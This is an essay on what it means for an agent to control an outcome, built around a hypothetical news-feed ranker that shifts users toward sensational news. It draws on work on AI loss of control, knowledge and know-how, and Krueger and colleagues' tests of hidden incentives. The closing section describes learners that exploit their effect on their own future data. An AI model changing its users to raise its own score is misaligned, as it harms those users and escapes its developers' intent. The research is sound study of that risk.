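In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives three conditions for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. The third requires that the agent's intentional states, such as its beliefs and goals, make the difference to its actions. That is, the agent would not perform the action without the relevant state, and would also perform it in similar circumstances if it had that state. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm, because he would not raise it without that intention and would raise it in similar meetings if he had the intention.

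List would ask whether the best explanation of an AI system's behavior sometimes refers to high-level states of this kind or always to the details of the algorithm. The ranker's click estimates might be such states. The ranker would not put a lurid crime story at the top of the feed if its estimate for the story were low, and on another similar day it would put the story there if the estimate were high. So if the estimates count as intentional states, the ranker has causal control over what it shows.

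List states the condition for actions, and users' tastes are an effect of the ranker's actions. We could try to extend the condition by putting the effect where the action was:

1. If the ranker's estimates for sensational articles were not high, 60% of its users would not prefer sensational news.
2. If those estimates were high in other similar circumstances, about 60% of its users would prefer it there too.

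The first is plausible, since without those estimates the feed would look more like policy A's, which leaves 30%. The second depends on the audience, and would be false if people clicked on crime stories out of boredom and never came to like them. For the company's actual audience, both could be true.

The extended condition is much weaker than the original, however, because the content of a state no longer has to match what it controls. List's intention to vote "yes" controls his voting "yes", but in the extended version a state about clicks controls tastes. Suppose a lamp in the committee room makes List's raised arm cast a shadow on the wall. Without his intention there would be no shadow, and with it in similar circumstances there would be one, so under the extended condition he controls the shadow. Whether he also controls the result of the vote depends on the other members. If eight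 of the nine have already voted in favour, the motion passes whatever he does. The condition therefore counts an agent as controlling some effects and not others, regardless of which effects the agent has in mind.

List's discussion partly supports the wider use. He borrows the term *control variable* from Adina Roskies, who defines it as a parameter whose changes lead to systematic changes in other variables of interest. The ranker's policy fits this definition, since switching it from A to B raises the share. But a control variable is a means of controlling an outcome, and need not itself control that outcome. The dial on a heater is a control variable for the temperature of a room, but nobody would say that the dial controls the temperature. After training, only the developer can switch the ranker's policy. Users' tastes are therefore controllable *through* the ranker, but it doesn't follow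 that the ranker controls them.

### The disturbance test

If making a difference to an outcome is enough to control it, then agents control a great many outcomes. A woman who sits reading in a small closed room warms it by breathing. Suppose the room is at 20°C with her there and would be at 18°C without her. The same would happen in any similar room, so the temperature depends reliably on what she does, but few people would say that she controls it.

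It is tempting to answer that she has a little control, because two degrees is a small difference. But fifty people could make the room stifling, and they would not be controlling its temperature either. The problem becomes visible when someone opens a window. The temperature drops to 15°C and she breathes as before, whereas a thermostat would turn on the heating. The defender of difference-making can therefore add a second requirement, *regulation*, which means keeping an outcome near some value by compensating for disturbances. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, trace this idea to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who in 1956 described a regulator as a mechanism that produces actions to counteract disturbances. (Regulation is not the only possible addition. Some theories of control add knowledge, and some accounts of responsibility add responsiveness to reasons.)

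Suppose that a public campaign against sensational news pushes the ranker's 60% down to 45%. Does the ranker compensate?

On the most natural way of filling in the example, the ranker does not bring the share back up. Its click estimates fall, as with the earlier school campaign, and it shows less sensational news, so the share stays at 45% or drops further. In this case the ranker amplifies the disturbance, whereas the woman's breathing does not when the window opens. If control requires regulation, the ranker does not control the share.

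Now suppose the estimates respond to individual users too slowly to matter, so the ranker keeps filling feeds as before. When the campaign ends, the share returns to 60%, because policy B leads this audience to that level. The ranker has not compensated for the drop, although the recovery looks like regulation from outside. To compensate, it would have to do something *because* the share had dropped, or because of whatever made it drop. Similarly, the woman has not compensated for anything when the room returns to 20°C because somebody shuts the window.

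A ranker can seem to do this. Suppose the company retrains it every night on the previous day's clicks. The campaign cuts clicks from 130 to 115 per 1,000 items shown. Over the next few weeks, retraining favours a milder kind of sensational story that wins back the readers who had turned away. Clicks return to 130 and the share returns to 60%. The disturbance changed the ranker's behaviour, and that change reversed the disturbance's effect. Judged by this episode alone, the ranker regulates the share even though its program has no variable for it.

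Suppose a different campaign makes readers prefer calmer news, but they keep opening the lurid stories out of habit. The share falls to 45% while every click figure stays the same, so retraining does nothing to raise it and it remains at 45%. Or suppose a political scandal pushes the share up to 75%. A system that regulated the share around 60% would bring it back down, but the ranker would be getting more clicks than ever, so retraining would reinforce its behavior. After the first campaign, the ranker seemed to hold the share at 60% only because tastes and clicks happened to fall and recover together.

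So the added requirement excludes the woman's breathing, but it also excludes the ranker when the range of disturbances is wider. Even the successful episode is not clearly the ranker's own doing, because its weights are fixed between one night and the next, and only the company's retraining changed them.

Regulation does not seem necessary for every kind of control. Bill cannot correct a dart once it has left his hand, but he has some control over where it lands. We can give him a score without any regulation because he intends to hit the bullseye. The ranker has no such intention, so if we drop regulation in its case, all that remains is that it makes a difference to the outcome, which is also true of the woman in the closed room.

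The requirement also threatens the idea it was supposed to support, that an agent can control an outcome it does not represent. A system that compensates for a drop in some outcome usually needs a state that registers the drop or its cause, and if that state affects what the system does, the system comes close to representing the outcome. (Some theorems about internal models are attempts to make this connection exact.) In the episode with nightly retraining, clicks played this role, since they carried information about tastes and retraining used them. The system may have represented tastes through clicks, or it may have represented only clicks, and the disjunction problem makes it hard to choose. Either way, regulation does not provide a clear example of control over something the system does not represent.

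### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues offer their own definition of control in the same paper, because they think much of the debate about losing control of AI lacks one. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever anyone did. Someone who tries to win the lottery without cheating might succeed, but not reliably.

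The definition distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it, though one thing can be both. A thermostat and a heating system can hold an office within two degrees of 20°C, but a person chose that temperature. The thermostat does not set and achieve goals of its own, so under this definition it is not in control, even when it regulates the temperature successfully.

In the ranker's case, the company is the entity, the ranker is the system and the goal is clicks. If nobody set the 60% as a goal, then neither the ranker nor the company controls it. This agrees with Shepherd's verdict, although Chin and colleagues would not measure control by a success rate. For them, what counts as plausible and reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal.

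Chin and colleagues' notion of a goal is looser than Shepherd's notion of an intention, so the verdict is less secure. Goals can be vague, and an observer can infer a goal that nobody stated. For example, they think the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although the field never explicitly adopted it. They also allow an AI system to count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Someone who watched policy B raise the share to 60% in one group of users after another might infer that the ranker has the goal of spreading a taste for sensational news.

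Chin and colleagues admit that attributing goals in this way can be rather subjective. The disturbance test makes it less so. If a system leaves the share at 45% whenever clicks have not moved, it is not pursuing the share, even if it regularly raises the share in ordinary conditions. Two of Chin and colleagues' requirements for control also suggest that the ranker does not control the share. One is a working *control loop*, in which the system senses the relevant part of its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. The ranker senses clicks but not tastes. The other is *requisite variety*, Ashby's term for having a large enough range of responses to deal with the disturbances that occur. With its weights fixed at policy B, the ranker has few ways to respond to a campaign.

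They also argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining any. One of their examples is recommender systems that radicalise social media users, which they describe as AI leading people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones. If policy B changes what readers want, the readers may have lost some control over their own goals, even though neither the ranker nor the company has gained it. So finding that the ranker does not control readers' tastes should not reassure them much.

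### A scale from influence to goal-relative control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity such as a spider's, to intentional action. We can grade control in a similar way.

*Influence* is the weakest relation. It requires only that the outcome depend in some way on what the agent does. Philosophers disagree about whether one particular event can be more of a cause than another. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend degrees of causation, arguing from psychological research that people think about causes this way and that the degrees give scientists useful information. If they are right, even influence comes in degrees.

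*Difference-making control* requires the outcome to vary systematically with what the agent does, and Kearns's effectiveness, fineness and extent measure how much of this control the agent has. *Regulation* depends on the size, variety and direction of the disturbances the agent can offset. *Goal-relative control* is Shepherd's success rate.

| | Woman breathing, room temperature | Ranker, users' tastes | Thermostat, room temperature | Bill, where the dart lands |
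|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference-making control | Slight | Considerable but coarse | Considerable | Considerable |
| Regulation | No | Only while tastes and clicks move together | Yes | Not once the dart has left his hand |
| Goal-relative control | Undefined | Undefined | Disputed, since a person sets the goal | 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82 |

The thermostat's last entry is disputed. Shepherd allows that systems that are not agents can have control in the engineer's sense, if we can model their behaviour in terms of goal states and the processes that bring those states about. Chin and colleagues would instead credit the person who chose the temperature.

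An agent can rank high on the scale while having little of what ranks lower. Mike's success rate with the dice is about 97%, but he does not regulate how they land, and throwing them differently would not improve his chances. By contrast, the choice between the ranker's two policies changes the share by 30 percentage points, but the ranker has no success rate.

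## Does control require knowledge, and knowledge of what?

None of the measures of control considered so far includes what the agent knows, although ignorance is an obvious reason to deny that someone is in control. The feed ranker has no state that represents its users' preferences, so it cannot know that it is changing them. If control requires knowing what one is doing, the ranker does not control those preferences.

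### Knowing what one is doing

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, defend a requirement of this kind. On their theory, an agent is in control of doing X at a given time if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It knows at that time that it is doing X.
2. It knows this because it is exercising its knowledge of how to do X.

Ryle's clumsy person shows why the second condition is needed. He may realise halfway through a tumble that he is tumbling, and then he and the clown both know that they are tumbling. But the clown knows it by using his knowledge of how to tumble, while the clumsy person finds out much as an onlooker would.

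The version of the ranker that uses a forecast of the 60% share to manage its stock of articles is in a similar position. If representing the share correctly counts as knowing it, this ranker knows what is happening to its users' tastes, but that knowledge comes from its forecasting module, not from knowing how to shift tastes. It meets the first condition at most, and the original ranker meets neither.

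Beddor and Pavese arrive at their theory by thinking about intentional action. They hold that anyone who does something intentionally is in control of doing it, so their theory implies that the person also knows they are doing it. This fits Anscombe's observation that it would be odd for someone intentionally sawing a plank to say he didn't know he was sawing it. It also fits a case from Mele and Moser. Fred is alone in the control room of a nuclear reactor that is about to explode. He can shut it down only by typing a ten-digit code he does not know. He types the first ten digits that come into his head, and they are correct. Fred intended to type the right code and did, but he had no control over whether he got it right. He did not know how to type the right code, or that he was typing it.

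These cases might also be explained without appeal to knowledge, if control is the ability to adjust what one is doing so that it goes to plan. Beddor and Pavese reply that an agent can adjust only if it successfully monitors what it is doing, and that successful monitoring is most naturally understood as knowledge. To show that justified true belief would not be enough, they describe a hunt. Artemis sees what looks like a deer, aims expertly and shoots. Her target is a life-size papier mâché statue, good enough to fool anyone, but a real deer is standing right behind it. The arrow goes through the statue and hits the deer. Artemis has excellent reasons for her true belief that she is shooting a deer, but it is true by luck, so most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. (Such cases are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier.) Shooting a deer also seems not to have been under her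 control, though it would have been if justified true belief were enough for monitoring and monitoring were enough for control.

The theory requires the agent to know that it is doing X, but not to know that it is doing X intentionally. Beddor and Pavese chose this weaker requirement because of an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock. Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water that is clean at noon but slowly gets dirtier, until by midnight it is filthier than the floors. At noon Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors. Suppose that anyone who acts intentionally knows that they are acting intentionally, and that knowledge needs a margin for error, so Sisyphus can know this about one moment only if it is still true a moment later. Then he is still intentionally cleaning a moment after noon, and he knows that too. Repeating this reasoning implies that he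 is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight, when he is making them dirtier. The weaker requirement blocks the argument at the first step. It implies only that Sisyphus knows he is cleaning, so the margin for error implies only that he is still cleaning a moment later, not that he is doing so intentionally.

This reply would not be enough if there were actions that people can only perform intentionally, as Anscombe thought greeting was, because an opponent could restate the argument using one of them. Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that there are any. They imagine a visitor, Glen, whose taxi driver maliciously tells him to greet people by waving his left hand, which is an insult. Glen mixes up his hands, waves the right one and gets a friendly greeting back. They think Glen intended to greet his acquaintance and did so, but not intentionally.

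### The carbon copier

Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies at once. The man does not know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. Davidson says that if all ten copies come out, the man made them intentionally, although he did not know he was doing so. Kirley, in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls this the most famous counterexample to the claim that intentional action requires knowledge, and reports that for many years most philosophers thought such cases decisive.

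Beddor and Pavese offer two replies. The first is that the man did not make ten copies intentionally, because someone who does not check what he is doing lacks the right sort of control. The second is to weaken the theory, so that perhaps the copier only has to know that he is using a possible means of making ten copies, and to know this by exercising his knowledge of how to make them. He certainly knows that he is pressing hard, which is one such means.

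Kirley describes a third, more recent defence, which interprets the knowledge as a progressive judgement, meaning one about what someone *is doing* rather than what they will have done. A person can know that she is baking a cake even if she never finishes it. The copier might likewise know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will succeed. This defence works well for long projects but is less convincing for the copier, because each stroke of the pen either marks the tenth sheet or fails to mark it while he is writing.

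The ranker does not meet the weakened theory's condition. It changes people's tastes by showing them sensational articles, but even if we say that it knows what it is showing, it does not know this by exercising any knowledge of how to change tastes.

### Is the theory circular?

Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, accept that intentional action requires control but deny that control requires knowledge. Their first objection is that Beddor and Pavese's theory may be circular, because it explains control by the exercise of know-how, and exercising know-how presumably involves carrying out an intention. Carter and Shepherd quote a separate paper in which Pavese says that it does.

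However, the intention has to lead to the action in the right way, as Davidson's case of the climber showed. Beddor and Pavese themselves discuss a philosopher whose intention to knock over his glass upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. The most natural diagnosis is that he lacked control, but using that to explain control would be circular. Other theorists can say he lacked control without circularity because they explain control differently. John Bishop, for example, holds that an agent has control when its behaviour is sensitive to its intention, so that a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour.

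One way to avoid the circularity is to use an idea from Ernest Sosa, who holds that in a genuine performance the success *manifests* the agent's competence. He treats manifestation as basic and does not define it. Carter and Shepherd admit that a theory built on this notion need not be circular, though they suspect that once we have manifestation we no longer need control to explain intentional action. Pavese has also tried to develop a reductive theory that would explain control in action by practical knowledge. It relies on structured practical modes of presentation, a more detailed version of a notion that many critics of Stanley and Williamson find obscure. If someone can describe these modes without mentioning control, the theory is not circular. The objection therefore seems to show that the theory is incomplete rather than false.

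### Simone and the golfer

Carter and Shepherd's second objection uses a case from Sosa. Instructors strap sleeping trainee pilots into cockpits and then wake them. Some cockpits are in real planes and others are simulators, and the trainees cannot tell which kind they are in. Simone wakes in a real plane and shoots her targets accurately. Carter and Shepherd think she plainly controls her shots, much more than a novice who woke in the same seat and fired haphazardly. But she does not seem to know that she is hitting real targets, since she could easily have been in a simulator and falsely believed the same thing.

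Simone's luck is different from Artemis's. Artemis's shot at a deer went wrong and a second accident corrected it, whereas nothing went wrong between Simone and her targets and only her surroundings were risky. Carter and Shepherd change the deer case to resemble Simone's. Artemis sees ten real deer, picks one and hits it with a well-aimed arrow. Unknown to her, the other nine are surrounded by invisible force fields that would have deflected the arrow. Carter and Shepherd judge that she controls this shot although she does not know that she is shooting a deer. If they are right, her lack of knowledge cannot be what deprived her of control in the original case.

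Beddor and Pavese could reply that Simone lacks control. Carter and Shepherd think this would make control far too fragile. Suppose a woman is dancing the macarena, as she has done hundreds of times, while a maniac on the other side of the world tosses a coin and will blow up the planet if it lands heads. It lands tails. If Simone lacks control merely because she could easily have been in a simulator, the dancer seems to lack it too, because the coin could easily have landed heads. To meet the objection that the bomb would destroy the dancer rather than interfere with her control, they add a second case, in which a drug has paralysed a patient's hand and left it without sensation. The drug usually lasts much longer, but this time the paralysis ends by noon. The patient believes, because of bad information, that the drug will wear off at noon, and at noon he clenches his fist without seeing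 or feeling it. Carter and Shepherd find it clear that he does this with control. Beddor and Pavese had already considered a similar patient, and they think that without any feedback it is less clear that the clenching is intentional.

On a better version of the reply, Simone controls whether she hits whatever is in her sights, but not whether it is real, because nothing she does affects which cockpit she wakes up in. But nothing a golfer does while putting affects whether there is a hole in the green either, and we do not usually conclude that he has no control over sinking the putt.

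Alternatively, Beddor and Pavese could say that Simone does know that she is hitting real targets. Experiments on cases with the same structure give this some support: people without training in the theory of knowledge tend to say that the person knows, while people who report such training are more likely to deny it. Beddor and Pavese would then have to give up the widely held principle that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Elsewhere they argue that whoever does something skilfully does it intentionally. So if Simone hits real targets skilfully, they must say that she hits them intentionally and therefore knows that she is hitting them.

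Even that reply would not explain the case of the golfer Justin Rose, who led the PGA Tour by holing 43% of his putts from 10 to 15 feet. He missed most of them, so on almost any theory of knowledge he does not know, as he strikes the ball, that he is sinking it. Yet he is among the best in the world at these putts, and it would be strange to say that he has no control. Carter and Shepherd make the same point about the footballer Megan Rapinoe, who put 48% of her shots on target, not counting penalties. Control is therefore compatible with a much higher rate of failure than knowledge is. These are stronger counterexamples than Simone's case to the claim that control requires knowledge, because they do not depend on a disputed judgement about simulators.

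The weakened theory can accommodate Rose if he at least knows that he is striking the ball in a certain way. But the means can be unreliable too. Rapinoe might have only a 65% chance of putting the right spin on the ball, in which case she does not know that she is doing that either. She no doubt knows that she is doing something more basic, such as kicking, but Carter and Shepherd see no reason to think that every controlled action depends on a component that never fails. They also consider someone who can raise her chance of getting something right from 40% to 60% by concentrating. She seems to have more control when she concentrates, though she does not know in either case that she is getting it right.

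These objections are persuasive, but they do not show that the ranker controls tastes. Simone aims at the targets, Rose aims at the hole and the copier aims at ten copies, so these cases show only that an agent can control what it is trying to do without knowing that it is doing it. On Beddor and Pavese's theory, the ranker lacks control over tastes because it does not know that it is changing them. On Shepherd's own theory, it has no success rate because it does not intend to change them.

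### Is know-how enough?

Carter and Shepherd also deny that control requires knowing how to do the thing, which is the second half of what Beddor and Pavese demand. They imagine a baseball player, Ichiro, who bats .350 against left-handed pitchers throwing fastballs, the best record in the league, and .150 against everyone else. He does not know how to hit baseballs in general, just as someone who has memorised one question and answer in Finnish does not know how to speak it. But he has control when he faces a left-hander who throws a fastball.

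The know-how must therefore be specific to the situation. One day Ichiro faces an underhand pitcher for the first time. He has no idea whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and hits the ball. His success is not luck, yet on Stanley and Williamson's view he does not know how to hit this pitcher, because he does not believe that his usual method will work. If know-how is instead just a practical ability that holds in these particular circumstances, Carter and Shepherd think that it is the same thing as control and so cannot explain control.

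They suggest that people often know how to do something because they have enough control over doing it, rather than the reverse. Someone has told Jim that three routes up a climbing wall are good ones for him, and he believes it. But two of them require moves that he can rarely make. Jim knows how to climb the wall only by the third route, and this seems to be because it is the only one on which he has enough control over his climbing.

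None of these theories has to require that the knowledge be conscious. Beddor and Pavese allow that a skilled athlete may be only implicitly aware of her movements. A harder case is the patient D.F., whose brain damage left her unable to recognise the shapes of objects. She made large errors when asked about orientation, such as judging a horizontal line to be vertical. But when Goodale and colleagues asked her in 1991 to post a card through a slot, she began turning it to the right angle as soon as she raised her hand. Carter and Shepherd report a dispute about whether she had the information under some mode of presentation, and do not try to settle it. In the terms used here, she represented the slot's orientation, because some state of hers carried information about it that her movements used. The ranker has no comparable state for its users' tastes, so it is not like a patient who controls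 something but cannot report it.

### The locked safe

Fred did not know what he was doing as he typed at the reactor, and before he touched the keyboard, he did not know what to do. Knowledge of means is a separate requirement from knowledge of one's current action, and a smaller version of Fred's problem makes it easier to define.

A woman stands in front of a locked safe. To open it, she must turn the dial either left and then right, or right and then left, but she does not know which. A wrong attempt locks the safe permanently. The correct sequence is left and then right. She is able to make those turns, but she cannot open the safe on purpose.

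Call the situation in which left-right is correct *s*₁ and the one in which right-left is correct *s*₂. She cannot tell these states apart, because everything she sees and remembers is the same in both. She has two actions, left-right and right-left. Let Opens(x) mean that doing x opens the safe, let ∃x mean "there is an action x such that", and let K mean "she knows that". A claim counts as known in a state if it is true in every state that she cannot tell apart from that one. The following claims differ only in whether K appears and where:

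- ∃x Opens(x): there is a way to open the safe.
- K ∃x Opens(x): she knows that there is a way.
- ∃x K Opens(x): there is a way of which she knows that it opens the safe, so she knows which way.

In *s*₁, left-right works. She knows that there is a way to succeed, because some action works in *s*₁ and some action works in *s*₂. But she does not know which way, since left-right fails in *s*₂ and right-left fails in *s*₁. Philosophers call her knowledge *de dicto* and not *de re*. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) points out that knowing which way implies knowing that there is a way, but knowing that there is a way does not imply knowing which.

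We can separate all three claims by changing what the woman is unsure about. Left-right is correct in *s*₁ throughout.

| How *s*₂ differs from *s*₁ | Is there a way in *s*₁? | Does she know that there is a way? | Does she know which way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe is jammed and nothing opens it | Yes | No | No |
| Right-left opens it instead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left-right still opens it, but it contains cash instead of papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

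The unknown fact can also be another agent's choice. In an example from Belardinelli's *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), player A secretly picks 0 or 1, and then player B picks 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. On her turn, B knows that one of her two moves wins, but not which one. She would know which if she knew A's choice. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) presents a logic that can specify who knows whose strategy. In one of its examples, an observer who knows another agent's strategy knows what will be true after that agent moves, while an observer who doesn't know the strategy knows only that one of two outcomes will follow.

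### Why the action must be the same in both states

A *strategy* is a rule that assigns actions to states. Consider the rule "turn left-right if left-right is correct, and right-left if right-left is correct". It opens the safe in both *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the woman can work this out without touching the dial. If any rule could count as a strategy, she would know that a particular strategy opens the safe, and we would have to say that she knows which way to turn the dial. But she cannot follow this rule, because she cannot tell *s*₁ from *s*₂.

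Logics of strategic ability exclude such rules by requiring strategies to be *uniform*. If the agent cannot tell *s* from *s*′, a strategy σ must assign the same action to both:

if *s* ~ *s*′, then σ(*s*) = σ(*s*′).

Fervari and colleagues assign actions to sets of states that the agent cannot tell apart, instead of to single states. They also require that the agent be able to carry out the action in every state in the set.

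A single uniform strategy has to succeed in *every* state that the woman cannot rule out, and it is not enough that each state has some uniform strategy that works. "Always turn left-right" works in *s*₁ and "always turn right-left" works in *s*₂. Both are uniform, so she knows that a working uniform strategy exists, but she does not know which one it is.

*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) distinguishes three conditions: a group has a strategy, it knows that it has one, and it knows what the strategy is. The paper illustrates them with an invented episode from the Battle of the Atlantic. A British convoy and a German U-boat each choose one of three routes. Everyone knows that Russian mines block one of the routes, but neither the British nor the Germans know that it is route 1. The British have broken the German code and learn that the U-boat will take route 2. Route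 3 is therefore safe, but as far as the British know, the mines might be on route 3, in which case they should take route 1. No route is safe in all the states that they cannot tell apart, so reading the German messages does not give them a strategy they can use. The British and the Russians together do have one, because the Russians presumably know where their own mines are.

Sometimes an agent can find out which action works before committing to one. In an example from Fervari and colleagues, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Without the allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With it, surgery is sure to work but pills might not. A test would show whether the patient has the allergy. The doctor knows how to cure the pain because one strategy works whether or not the patient has the allergy. He can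 run the test, then operate if it is positive and prescribe pills if it is negative. Without the test, he would know only that there is a cure. In their logic, an agent knows how to achieve a goal if and only if it has a uniform strategy that it can carry out and that always ends, after finitely many steps, in a state where the agent knows it has reached the goal.

It therefore matters that the safe locks after one wrong attempt. If the woman had two attempts, she could try left-right and then right-left, and this single strategy would open the safe whichever combination was correct. She would then know how to open it without knowing the combination. How much an agent has to know in advance depends on whether it can recover from a mistake.

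Knowing how to do two things separately also does not imply knowing how to do them together. Fervari and colleagues observe that someone may know how to get drunk and how to drive but not how to drive when drunk. Similarly, the news company might know how to get 130 clicks per 1,000 items (with policy B) and how to keep the sensational share at 30% (with policy A), but not how to do both at once.

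These logics idealise agents in at least two ways. In the system of Fervari and colleagues, anyone who knows how to do something also knows that they know how. Piñeros Glasscock's argument gives reason to doubt that such principles hold for human beings. The logic avoids the problem by sorting states into sharply separated sets. But the water in Sisyphus's bucket changes so gradually that he could not tell any moment from the next, although he can easily tell noon from midnight. The logics also require that, to know how to do something, an agent must have an action that succeeds in every state the agent cannot rule out. By that standard, Justin Rose does not know how to sink a 12-foot putt. His knowledge is weaker, something like knowing which stroke gives him a good chance.

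### Power that its holder cannot use

Theories of social power must also choose whether power requires only that a way to produce an effect exists, or also that the person knows of it. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, draws on Bertrand Russell and treats power as the ability to produce intended and foreseen effects. Suppose a woman inherits enough shares to dismiss the head of a company, but the letter telling her so gets lost in the post. In one sense she is able to dismiss him, because a single instruction from her would do it. But she does not know that any instruction of hers would dismiss him, so she cannot set out to do it.

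Someone who wants to know who is running the company can ignore her for now. The head of the company can't ignore her if he has heard about the shares, because one letter would make her power usable. Both senses of power are useful, but the requirement that a way merely exists is easy to meet. Anyone at a keyboard could type some string of characters that would get them into a stranger's bank account, and nobody would call them powerful for that.

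The ranker's owners can be in the heiress's position. Suppose the company wants only 30% of its users to prefer sensational news. The weights for policy A and policy B are in two unlabeled files, and the company can load only one. Its choice changes the share of users who prefer sensational news by 30 percentage points whether or not anyone knows which file is which, so the company has difference-making control over its users' tastes. But if it picks a file at random, its success rate at reaching 30% is only 0.5.

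Now suppose the engineers first try each file on a small group of users and survey them, as the doctor runs a test, and learn which file holds policy A. Loading that file has the same effect on users as it would have had before the survey, so the company's difference-making control has not changed. But its goal-relative control has risen from 0.5 to 1, because it can now choose the file that serves its goal.

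Using control on purpose therefore requires knowledge of means, at least when success depends on choosing between actions and nothing else guides the choice. "Knowledge" may be slightly too strong a word. Carter and Shepherd describe a man, Charlie, whose instructions for changing a light bulb are correct only because of a lucky printing error. His belief about how to change the bulb may not be knowledge, but he can still use it to change the bulb. An engineer who relied on a label that was correct by luck could likewise load policy A on purpose. The company still needs some information that leads it to the right file. Ichiro manages without believing that his method will work, but his reflexes and training guide him as such information would guide the company.

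A person can control something on purpose without knowing that they are succeeding, as Rose shows. Regulation requires a signal that the outcome has moved or is about to move, but the signal need not be knowledge. A thermostat regulates temperature, and few people would say that it knows anything. Making a difference requires neither a signal nor a choice of means, so the ranker can change its users' tastes by 30 percentage points without any information about them.

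## How do trained systems come to change outcomes that nobody gave them as goals?

The ranker can shift its users' tastes without any information about those tastes because its training did not need that information either. Training scores a program's behaviour and adjusts the weights to raise the score, regardless of why it rises. If the score rises partly because the program changes its users, training will favour a program that changes them, even though no part of the program represents the change.

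An effect can also accompany behaviour that scores well without contributing to the score. Suppose the engineers compare the two policies after one week, before anyone's tastes have had time to change. Policy B gets 130 clicks per 1,000 items and policy A gets 100, because people open lurid headlines even when they would rather read something else. Training selects B, and tastes change only over the following months, so the change cannot have contributed to the selection.

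Now suppose that most users dislike sensational news at first, so policy B earns 90 clicks in its first week. After two months, 60% of them prefer sensational news, and B earns 130. Training picks A if the engineers compare the policies after one week, but it picks B if they wait two months, because by then B has changed users' tastes.

To tell selection from accompaniment, we can ask what training would have picked if tastes had stayed fixed. This test does not always separate the two clearly. If B would have earned 115 clicks with fixed tastes, the shift in tastes accounts for half of B's lead over A, but training would have picked B anyway.

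### A hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this problem and introduced the first tests for it. A distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a system receives, and it is auto-induced if the system's own behaviour causes it. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might change their interests, or drive away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Some auto-induced shifts are good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it crash less often.

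Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. None of these definitions refers to what the learner represents. In the example where B starts with 90 clicks, the incentive to shift tastes is present throughout, but it is hidden from a learner that compares results after one week and revealed to one that compares them after two months.

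They built two simple environments, called unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on its own target, but it lowers the expected error on the other number at the next step by σ², that number's usual variance. If σ² is above 0.25, a worse prediction now can therefore reduce the total error over the two steps. The learner fails the test if it makes such predictions.

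In the other test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more in the current round and costs 1 in the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the learner has come to exploit its effect on its own future.

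With ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop*, a second training process that compares whole learners with one another. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same and each learner's own training remained short-sighted, but learners in large populations often failed.

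The reason is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. The outer loop scores each learner on its reward in the last round of the interval. By then a steady cooperator is earning 0 and a steady defector −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner. They were also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act.

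A longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because learners sometimes failed even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation between cooperation and reward, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, which tends to raise its current reward. To check this, they replaced the outer loop with Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience. The learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions the researchers had set up for the purpose.

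These learners are too simple to represent the effect they exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the learner is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and it receives no information about the previous round. That number carries information about the next round, just as the ranker's weights carry information about tastes, but the learner does not use that information.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that replaces it, and gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and T = 1 the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

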